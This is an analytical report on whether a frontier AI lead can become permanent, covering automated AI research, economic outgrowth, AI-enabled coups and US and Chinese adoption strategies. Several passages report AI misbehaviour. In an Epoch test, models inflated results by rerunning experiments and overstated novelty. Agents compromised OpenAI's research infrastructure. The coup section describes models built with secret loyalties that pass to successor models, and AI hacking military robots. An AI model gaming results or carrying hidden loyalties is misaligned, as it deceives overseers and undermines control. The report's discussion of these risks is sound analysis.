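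A temporary lead can become permanent only if the leader widens the gap faster than followers can copy its advances, and turns its better AI into weapons, wealth or political control before anyone stops it. The leader also has to keep control of the AI. On this point, the dominance doctrine conflicts with the view that superintelligence will escape human control.

### How a lag of months becomes a large gap

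Suppose a follower always reaches the leader's level of capability six months later. If capability doubles every D months, the leader is ahead by a factor of

2^(6/D)

| Time for capability to double | Leader's advantage | Leader's chance of winning a contest (m = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.4 times | 59% |
| 6 months | 2 times | 67% |
| 3 months | 4 times | 80% |
| 1 month | 64 times | 98% |

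The lag is the same in every row, but the leader goes from a slight favourite to a near-certain winner, even when luck matters a lot. The exact ratios mean little because capability has no natural unit, but any fixed lag gives the leader a larger advantage when progress is faster.

But the lag may not stay fixed. If AI also helps followers copy 12 times faster, a six-month lag shrinks to two weeks, and at monthly doubling the leader's advantage is back to 1.4 times. The argument therefore holds only if AI speeds up the leader's discoveries more than it speeds up imitation.

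It also requires research to keep accelerating. Better AI can do more research, but each further improvement may be harder to find. Suppose every doubling of capability also doubles the rate at which AI does research, and the first doubling takes 12 months. If each doubling requires 1.5 times as much research as the one before, the second takes nine months and the third less than seven. After its first doubling, the leader is about 1.4 times as capable as a follower six months behind on the same path. After its tenth, less than four years from the start, it is about 17 times as capable. But if each doubling requires three times as much research as the one before, the second takes 18 months and the third 27, so the six-month lag matters less and less.

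Automated research can make a lead permanent only if it helps the leader more than its rivals. If every developer automated its research on the same day, they would all speed up, and any differences would come from their chips and data. An Anthropic pitch to investors, which Amadori and colleagues quote, predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up in later cycles. It is too early to rule that out, but in autumn 2026 followers were still only six or seven months behind the best public models.

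### What AI already does in AI research

OpenAI's researchers now give a large share of their daily work to AI agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, reports that by mid-August the median researcher used over $600 of AI a day at list prices. The agents did 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human labour. In a November follow-up, OpenAI put the median at $2,400 a day. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the heaviest users spend up to $23,000 a day.

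The agents also now need less help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimates of how often they finish tasks without human intervention. From March to October, the share rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Estimated success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

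These figures don't show that research as a whole is moving twice as fast. According to OpenAI's September article, the tasks agents do worst will take up more of researchers' time and become the bottleneck. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic to try to measure the overall effect. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributes 80% of the acceleration to AI, which implies that Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help. METR's estimate of the overall speed-up varies from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how it analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when it includes other companies'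 models.

METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in AI R&D over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without people, less than a year away. But outsiders can't check much of the evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

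The results were less impressive in an Epoch AI test described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). Two models tried to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published and the models had never seen. In the human method, a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Each AI had 3,000 hours of chip time and had to come up with an idea, implement it, run experiments and analyse the results. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous assessment, but only 15% after Epoch AI adjusted for how much the method slowed training. Claude Fable 5's method brought no real improvement.

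Both models inflated their results by repeating almost identical training runs until one scored well by chance. Their write-ups also made existing ideas sound new. Newer models whose training data probably included the published method did better but still didn't match it, so the models had trouble both coming up with ideas and carrying them out.

The test covers only one discovery, and Owen and Bye say that recent models do far better than those of a year earlier would have done. The result is also compatible with METR's estimate, because agents can make a company much faster by writing code and watching experiments while people supply the ideas and check the results. In that case, a lead in AI helps the leader's researchers but doesn't yet replace them.

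### Forecasts that differ by a decade

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel predicts in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) that AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. His main reason is that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics in which AI has advanced fastest. Developers mostly want methods that measurably improve a model, whether or not anyone understands why they work, so persistence and the ability to combine known ideas may be enough to find them.

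Mathematics may be a misleading guide, however. A computer can often check a proof with little computation, but testing a training method may require an expensive training run, and a method that works on a small model can fail on a large one.

The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. Daniel Kokotajlo, the other guest, puts the chance above 50%. They agreed that the difference isn't huge and that society needs a plan in either case. A government worried about a rival's permanent dominance would find it hard to ignore even a 20% chance within about two years.

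### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A leader might also come to dominate peacefully, by growing its economy until everyone else's is insignificant by comparison. Economies that grow at the same percentage rate keep their relative sizes, so if US output is eight times Britain's today, it would still be eight times as large in a century.

Forethought argues that this could change once AI and robots can do nearly all work, because a country could then turn output directly into more workers, who would produce more output. Growth would speed up as the economy got bigger. In the essay's simple model, a country that starts with output Y₀ has, after *t* years,

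Y = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where k sets the pace. Take two separate economies that start at 60 and 40, with k = 1/1800. The larger one initially grows by about 3.3% a year and the smaller by 2.2%. After 20 years they have reached 180 and 72, and after 27 years 600 and 100. The larger economy's share of the total has risen from 60% to 86%. The formula would make its output infinite after 30 years, so growth has to slow at some point, but the gap could be enormous by then. Forethought acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to accelerate growth significantly.

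Both economies have the same AI, and the bigger one pulls ahead because of its size rather than a better model. This starts once AI's absolute capability is high enough to replace most workers. A frontier lead matters if it lets a country become the bigger economy in the first place, or if it keeps other countries from getting the technology.

Trade among other countries makes it much harder for one country to outgrow the rest of the world. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if the countries producing the other three quarters traded freely with each other, they would outgrow it. Forethought thinks a country or trading bloc would need more than half of world output. A rise like Britain's during the industrial revolution could take the US share to about 70%, and the US and its allies together already produce more than half. Cutting off the rest of the world would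 hurt the bloc's own economy at first, since no country can make advanced chips alone, but a bloc that expected to double its output every year might accept that.

Forethought's biggest reason for doubt is that other countries could copy the leading country's technology. American AI companies would earn the most by selling their services to places that already have workers and machines. For example, an AI might direct a German factory's staff as they build better robots, which would then be in Germany. To stop this, the US government would have to block sales that its companies badly want to make. Forethought concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a concerted effort to keep its technology from spreading.

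Even a country with 90% of world output would eventually lose that lead if its technology reached a limit and others caught up. It could make the lead last by claiming resources that nobody owns yet. Most of these are in space. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches Earth, for example. If the country took 90% of the solar system's resources while it was ahead, it would stay ahead after others had the same technology, but it is unclear whether rivals would let it take them.

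### Seizing power at home

A small group could use AI to take over its own country before trying to dominate others. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three ways in which AI far more capable than today's would make this easier:

- Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only them.
- The head of an AI company could build secret loyalties into its models, which would pass them on to the models they help to build.
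- A few people could have exclusive access to AI that is better than any human expert at designing weapons, hacking or planning.

Today even a dictator depends on people who might refuse an order. Loyal AI soldiers remove that check once they can do those people's jobs adequately, so a president could use them even if every other country had better ones. Exclusive access depends on having better AI than one's opponents, but those opponents are the courts, the police and the rest of the army, not foreign rivals. Secret loyalties depend on both absolute capability and relative advantage, because the AI has to be capable enough for a government to deploy, and the plotters benefit from being better at hiding the loyalty than auditors are at finding it.

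The plotters may not need to defeat the whole army. Davidson and colleagues note that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. An AI that hacks the military's robots could seize that much force without building any weapons.

A coup in the country with the best AI could also lead to global dominance. The new rulers could order companies not to sell technology abroad, which would remove the main obstacle to the country's economy outgrowing the rest of the world's. They could use AI to keep their regime in power after they or their supporters had died.

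### Obstacles to permanent dominance

AI research depends on experiments that run on chips, so a chip shortage could limit how much AI researchers speed it up. If a project spends 60% of its time on thinking and coding and 40% waiting for training runs, infinitely fast AI researchers would make it only 2.5 times as fast. Supporters of the dominance doctrine reply that AI could also speed up the design and production of chips. A shortage could also slow followers more than leaders. In *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* (2026), the chip analyst Dylan Patel expects the two companies to outbid everyone else because they earn more from each chip. Even then, the two would still be competing for first place.

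Leaks and imitation have closed many earlier gaps. Forethought notes that even OpenAI's announcement of o1, which included a graph of how performance rose with inference, made the model much easier to reproduce. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* replies that leaks will dwindle when AI does the research, because no human employees will know the secrets. They think even a small nation could then outgrow the world with a head start of years, or perhaps months, if nobody attacked or embargoed it.

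This reply is stronger when the leader keeps its AI to itself than when it sells it. Suppose the leader is six months' progress ahead, and its AI doubles its speed. If followers continue at the old pace, the gap after a year is 18 months' progress. If they can buy the same AI and speed up just as much, the gap stays at six months' progress, which they can now make in three months. But a leader that stops selling its AI gives up the revenue that pays for its chips.

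Rivals might also act before the lead becomes decisive. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that states would sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance, with cyberattacks or, if those failed, strikes on data centres. To act in time, these states would have to know how fast the leader was progressing, which is difficult if its best models are secret. Aschenbrenner's answer, which Amadori and colleagues quote, is that once rivals are clearly going to lose, the leader should offer them a share of the benefits and promise not to interfere in their affairs. Rivals might doubt the promise, since nobody could enforce it against a leader with a decisive advantage.

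Nuclear weapons make conquest extremely dangerous, because an attacker has to destroy or intercept almost all of them. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to overcome even this deterrent, with robot factories building thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. Until someone builds those factories, a follower with nuclear weapons can probably deter an invasion. But it can't credibly use them to prevent a rival's economy from growing a hundred times larger, or to stop a coup inside that rival.

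A temporary lead may end before the leader can turn its ideas into physical power. Forethought considers a company that has a monopoly on the best AI for nine months before competitors catch up. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of productive physical capital, such as factories and machines. If the company starts with $1 trillion and its robots and factories double every month, it has $512 trillion after nine months, more than the rest of the world. If they double once a year, which was Forethought's estimate for the period just after AI matches people, it has $1.7 trillion. Faster doubling becomes more plausible after a burst of automated AI research, according to a later addition to the essay. A leader can also avoid some of this delay by hacking or buying what others have already built.

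The leader could also lose control of its own AI. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. The company shut down a service used for training and, for two weeks, paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to release. Such precautions reduce a lead, and a company that skips them to stay ahead may create a system it can't stop. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that Christiano, an AI safety researcher, sees a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down. If such a system pursued its own goals, its developer would have no advantage over anyone.

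### Sharing access to the best models

Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI companies share their most advanced capabilities with several independent institutions. They also want governments to buy military AI from more than one provider and ensure that no single person can direct enough of it to stage a coup.

These institutions may need more than adequate AI. An auditor using last year's model may miss secret loyalties hidden in this year's model. Sharing access to frontier models removes the relative advantage that makes exclusive access dangerous, without requiring anyone to slow development.

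Suppose each holder of a frontier model has a 10% chance of trying to seize power. If there are five holders and any three can block the other two, a takeover needs at least three to join in. The chance of that is about 0.9% if they decide independently, compared with a 10% chance of an attempt when there is only one holder.

Sharing access more widely, however, raises the risk of harm that one holder can do alone, such as releasing an engineered virus. If each holder has a 1% chance of doing so, the risk is 1% with one holder, 5% with five and about 40% with fifty. Sharing with a handful of institutions therefore reduces the danger of a coup while only modestly raising this risk, but giving everyone the same access could be disastrous if the model makes such weapons easy to build and hard to defend against.

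Developers can reduce this risk by controlling how they share. A parliament's auditors could use a frontier model on the developer's own servers without holding its weights, and with safeguards against weapons work. But the developer could then cut them off when their work was needed, so they would also need a legal right to access or a second supplier. The holders also have to be independent of one another. Five agencies that all answer to the same president would offer much less protection than calculated.

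## National strategies built on leading and on adoption

Governments have to decide how to spend money on AI before anyone knows whether a lead in it can become permanent. They can try to have the best models or to get ordinary businesses, schools and hospitals to use good ones. The most developed case for adoption comes from Jeffrey Ding's research on earlier industrial revolutions.

### Two theories of how countries rise

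A common explanation for the rise of great powers is that they dominate *leading sectors*, new industries that grow very fast. The first country to enter such an industry earns profits that rivals can't compete away, and it uses them to build wealth and military strength. On this theory, a government should help its companies invent first and stop the inventions from leaking abroad.

Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries rise by spreading *general-purpose technologies* through their whole economies. Ding lists three features of these technologies in *China's AI Implementation Gap*. They keep improving, they come to be used in many industries, and their full benefits come only after people invent other things to go with them, such as refrigerators and washing machines in the case of electricity.

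Spreading a technology widely can raise national output more than dominating a single industry. If an industry that makes up 2% of the economy doubles its productivity, national output rises by about 2%. If a new technology makes 60% of the economy 10% more productive, output rises by 6%.

The theories also differ on timing and skills. In the leading-sector theory, dominating a sector brings benefits early and requires brilliant scientists, while in the general-purpose technology theory, spreading the technology takes decades and requires many competent engineers. Ding calls the colleges and training systems that produce these engineers *skill infrastructure*.

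Inventing something gives a country a head start in using it, as Ding (2023) told a US Senate committee in *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*. But countries also use each other's inventions. Ding cites an estimate that 93% of productivity growth in rich countries came from knowledge that originated abroad.

### How the United States overtook Britain

The economist Angus Maddison estimated that output per person was about 30% higher in Britain than in the United States in 1870, but 8% higher in the United States by 1913. Leading-sector theory would have favoured Germany, whose chemists led their field and whose firms made more than 80% of the world's synthetic dyes.

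Ding's explanation begins with machine tools, such as lathes and milling machines, which cut metal to precise shapes. With good enough tools, a factory can make interchangeable parts, so nobody has to file each piece by hand to make it fit. American armouries developed this method for guns. Makers of sewing machines adopted it next, then makers of bicycles and cars. Each new industry could hire machinists and buy tools that earlier industries had paid to develop.

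In an interview with Stanford HAI, Stanford University's AI institute, Ding says that Britain, France and Germany were scientifically more advanced than the United States and made very sophisticated machine tools of their own. But American firms used such tools in more industries.

Ding thinks they could do so because the United States had enough mechanical engineers, while Britain trained too few. In 1862, Congress gave the states land to pay for colleges that taught engineering and agriculture. The historian David Noble counted about half a dozen American engineering schools at that time and 126 in 1917. The number of engineers graduating each year rose from 100 in 1870 to 4,300 just before the First World War. Few of them had to invent anything, because factories needed people who could choose, install and repair machines that others had designed.

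The comparison with Germany is less convincing. On Maddison's figures, German output per person grew by 1.6% a year between 1870 and 1913, almost as fast as the 1.8% in the United States. The American economy became so much larger mainly because the US population more than doubled, while Germany's grew by two thirds.

### What critics say

*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) collects reviews of Ding's book and his reply. The reviewers mostly welcome the focus on diffusion but raise several problems. Daniel Drezner objects that people can recognise a general-purpose technology only in hindsight, so the theory explains the past better than it guides policy. Ding replies that researchers can get early signs from patents by counting how many different fields use a new technology's vocabulary.

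Drezner also points out that if technologies take decades to bring benefits, a country's rise begins long before anyone notices it, and few politicians plan that far ahead. Ding accepts that such planning is hard, but thinks governments can at least avoid harming themselves with policies such as turning away Chinese students who would become AI engineers in the United States.

Japan, one of Ding's main cases, dominated consumer electronics in the 1980s but never overtook the United States. Ding attributes this to the wider spread of computers through the American economy, while David Kang thinks Japan had too few people. China has four times the US population, so it could match total US output with a quarter of the output per person. Ding replies that power depends on efficiency as well as size, and that Japan was a serious challenger in the early 1990s, with output per person at about 85%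 of the US level. This shows that Japan is a fair test case, but not that slow adoption held it back, because with about half as many people, Japan would have needed roughly twice the US output per person to match total US output.

Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen ask whether AI might differ from earlier technologies because it replaces workers so quickly and can drive its own spread. This could undermine the central mechanism of Ding's theory. Machine tools spread only as fast as people learned to use them, but an AI model might supply much of the engineering skill needed to adopt it. A country with few AI engineers would then be at less of a disadvantage than Ding's history suggests.

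Ding told the Senate committee that the theory concerns long-run economic growth and applies less to military power, control over supply chains and national prestige, where it may be right to look first at who invents. But even in military matters, he added, the first army to field a weapon can still take a long time to equip and train all its units.

### What the two governments have planned

In July 2025, the Trump administration published "Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan". Its three parts cover innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. The plan addresses adoption as well as the frontier. It describes slow adoption, especially in large, established organisations, as a bottleneck, and proposes places where companies can test AI under relaxed rules. It also encourages open-weight models and calls for exporting complete packages of American chips, models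 and software.

China's State Council issued its "AI Plus" plan a month later. The plan covers six areas, including industry, public services and scientific research. It calls for the "penetration rate" of AI agents and devices with built-in AI to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The plan doesn't define this rate, so a phone that comes with an AI assistant might count even if its owner never uses it. Victor Seow, another of Ding's reviewers, asks the more general question of whose measures determine what counts as successful adoption.

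China also wants to lead. Its 2017 national AI plan aimed to make it the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and AI Plus includes measures to improve basic models and computing power. The United States has put more emphasis on the frontier. *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa* (Munga, 2026) reports that in 2026 President Trump renamed AI "super intelligence" and set up a Super Intelligence Force to keep the country ahead and manage the risks.

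The difference is therefore one of emphasis. In *China Is Running a Different AI Race*, Osaji (2026) thinks Beijing has recognised that the country with the most powerful model may not become the dominant AI power, and so promotes cheap, open-weight models that other countries can easily adopt. But China may also have had little choice. It has about a seventh of the United States' AI computing power, and the Associated Press of Pakistan reports that Chinese developers found cheaper ways to build models because they couldn't get Nvidia's best chips. A country in that position would probably emphasise cheap models whatever it believed about the sources of power.

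### How widely each country uses AI

Ding told the Senate committee in 2023 that China had a "diffusion deficit", meaning that it was much better at inventing technologies than at spreading them. He divided the indicators in a global innovation index into two groups and averaged each country's world rankings. His other evidence included cloud computing, through which many firms get access to AI. Figures for factory robots from the International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, don't fit the same pattern:

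| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Average world rank for innovation (2020) | 11.9 | 13.8 |
| Average world rank for diffusion (2020) | 26.9 | 47.2 |
| Firms using cloud computing (2018) | over 85% | less than half the US rate |
| Factory robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers (2023) | 295 | 470 |

Ding had listed industrial robots among the technologies that Chinese businesses were slow to adopt, so his picture of Chinese manufacturing is out of date. Some of the obstacles he describes may have lasted longer. Censorship rules make it harder to release models that can write about any subject, and large state-owned companies hesitate to put their data in the cloud. In an April 2025 interview, *Jeffrey Ding on the Diffusion of AI Technology* (Wang, 2025), Ding said the United States was still better placed because more of its colleges can train ordinary AI engineers and its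 universities work more closely with industry.

Generative AI has spread fast in China and the United States. The China Internet Network Information Center, a state body, counted 515 million users in June 2025, which was 36.5% of the population and about twice as many as six months earlier. Microsoft estimated that 28% of working-age Americans used AI in the second half of 2025. That ranked the United States 24th in the world, far behind the United Arab Emirates at 64%, so building the best models doesn't guarantee that a country's people use AI the most.

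Growth depends more on how businesses use AI, which is harder to measure. In August 2025, 9.7% of US firms told the Census Bureau that they had used AI to produce goods or services in the previous two weeks, up from 3.7% two years before. When the Bureau later asked about use in any part of the business, the figure was about 18%. Neither question distinguishes a firm that has reorganised its work around AI from one where an employee occasionally uses it to draft an email, although in Ding's theory the productivity gains come from reorganisation.

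These surveys cover different groups, so they can't show which country is ahead. They do suggest that China's deficit is smaller among consumers and in factories than Ding's older figures imply.

### Adoption in other countries

A country can also try to gain influence by getting foreigners to use its technology. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, told the US Senate in 2025 that America had to win a diffusion race as well as an innovation race. By one measure, China is ahead in diffusion. Munga reports that developers have built more than 150,000 models from Alibaba's open-weight Qwen family on Hugging Face, compared with 83,000 from Google's models.

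Munga argues that African developers use Chinese models because they want something affordable that they can adapt and run themselves, not because they are choosing China. The Ugandan developer of Sunflower, a multilingual model, built it on Qwen 3 but used Google's open-weight Gemma for newer work, and neither choice had to do with being at the frontier. Small Gemma models cost about the same to train, but they needed less computing power to run, worked on phones and could handle speech, which matters where many people can't read.

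Sunflower also shows how little control open weights give a supplier. Alibaba couldn't have stopped the developer from leaving, and it can't switch off copies that people have already downloaded. This is part of why open-weight models are popular. The supplier may still gain some influence, though much less than a bank has over a borrower. Engineers get used to its tools and may buy its cloud services, and its models can spread its government's view of sensitive subjects.

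China has financial influence in Africa too. Ninsiima (2026), in *How China-Africa Relations Are Shaping the Geopolitics of AI*, describes China as the continent's largest bilateral creditor and links its AI ambitions there to minerals and investment in digital infrastructure. The Atlantic Council, a US think tank, suggests that financing and powering data centres may matter more than having the top-ranked model. If so, a Chinese-financed data centre could give Beijing more lasting influence than thousands of Qwen downloads, because data centres are slow to replace.

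American companies also compete for these users. The Star's *Africa emerges as new arena in US-China competition over artificial intelligence* (2026) describes how Google has worked with African universities and released a collection of speech data as part of its project to support the world's 1,000 most widely used languages.

### When Washington switched off the best models

Users of a closed model depend on its developer and on the developer's government. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models, Mythos and Fable. *Sovereign by necessity?* recounts that the order covered foreigners living in the United States and, at first, Anthropic's foreign employees. The company couldn't sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans.

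Customers who reached the models through large cloud platforms lost access at the same time, and some businesses had to stop work partway through. On 26 June, the department exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for the more specialised model. International access to the more widely used model returned on 1 July, after 19 days, with tighter safeguards.

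The government reportedly acted because a way around the models' safeguards had exposed their hacking abilities. It doesn't seem to have been trying to extract anything from other countries. Still, the episode showed that Washington could cut off its allies within days and then choose whom to readmit. A state that controls the hub of a network can shut out others that rely on it, a kind of power the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman call a *chokepoint*. The United Arab Emirates has already accepted limits on its cooperation with China as part of a partnership that gives it American AI technology.

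Using a chokepoint encourages others to find a way around it. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight. Similar concerns led Europe, Russia and China to spend tens of billions of dollars on their own satellite navigation systems, because the United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate until 2000 and could still deny it in a crisis. American AI companies would also lose revenue each time their government cut off foreign customers, who provide a growing share of it.

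### Ways to depend less

The leverage depends on how much better the frontier model is than the best substitute. A tax office that loses access to the best model can probably manage with an open-weight model that is six or seven months behind, but a national cyber defence agency may not be able to if its opponents still have a better one.

Switching to another closed model is quick, but most alternatives are also American. Other leading US developers have reportedly accepted government approval of who can buy their most advanced systems.

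Open-weight models are a better hedge, but new versions are not guaranteed. China could stop its companies from releasing them, for example if criminals used Chinese models against Chinese targets. In July 2026, start-up founders and companies including Microsoft and Nvidia protested after reports that the United States might restrict access to Chinese open-weight models. *Sovereign by necessity?* therefore advises governments to keep their own copies of the weights and the hardware to run them. The copies would slowly fall behind newer models, but governments would have time to look for an alternative.

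Researchers outside the main AI-producing countries also depend on what developers choose to share. Brookings' *Is open-access AI the great safety equalizer for African countries* quotes an African safety researcher who has faced scepticism when asking for access to models.

Building a frontier model at home would remove this dependence, but few countries can afford it. On current trends, a single large training run will cost more than $1 billion by 2027, and the cost keeps rising. Other kinds of independence are much cheaper, by the rough estimates in *Sovereign by necessity?*:

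| What a country builds | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| Its own data centres to run open-weight or licensed models for government and essential services | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars |
| An open-weight model adapted to its languages | Less than $10 million per model |
| The staff to test and operate AI systems | Tens of millions of dollars a year |

Even these investments don't bring full independence. A foreign partner, usually an American one, takes part in about 70% of the national AI projects tracked by the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank. The chips also nearly always come from abroad. But installed chips keep working if the supplier stops selling new ones, so a country that owns its hardware has much longer to react to a cutoff than one that rents a model.

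### When each strategy would be right

The choice depends heavily on how fast AI improves. Suppose AI makes the firms that use it more productive, and this gain doubles every D months as models get better. A country whose models are seven months behind, as China's are on average, then gets a smaller gain per firm. To get the same total benefit, it needs more firms to use AI, by a factor of

2^(7/D)

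| Time for the gain to double | Adoption the follower needs, relative to the leader's |
|---|---|
| 24 months | 1.2 times |
| 12 months | 1.5 times |
| 6 months | 2.2 times |
| 3 months | 5 times |

If 30% of the leader's firms use AI, the follower needs 37% of its own firms to use it in the first row, which a good adoption policy might achieve. In the last row it needs 150%, which is impossible. The example assumes that firms in both countries use their own country's best model and that better models keep making them more productive.

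How long adoption takes also matters. If AI spread as slowly as earlier general-purpose technologies, adoption would take 30 years, and a seven-month lag would be only 2% of that time. But if AI agents learn to fit themselves into a company's work, adoption might take only a few years. The frontier leader could then have both the best models and widespread use, unless its laws or voters slowed adoption. It is too soon to tell from the 2025 plans which is happening.

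The choice between leading and adopting also depends on what a government wants. Historical evidence favours adoption for long-run growth, although it comes from only a few cases. The frontier matters more for security, because a country with slightly worse AI may lose a contest outright, and nobody can rule out that a lead will become decisive. But security also requires adoption, since armies and power companies have to put the technology to use.

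Choosing a strategy for influence abroad is harder, because open-weight models spread quickly but leave the supplier with little control, while closed models give the supplier control but lose customers when a government uses it. The United States can probably keep more influence by making its access rules predictable than by extending its lead by another month or two. Countries that can't build frontier models have a simpler decision. The Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation cited in *Sovereign by necessity?*, expects them to fall behind mainly if they fail to use the AI they can already get.
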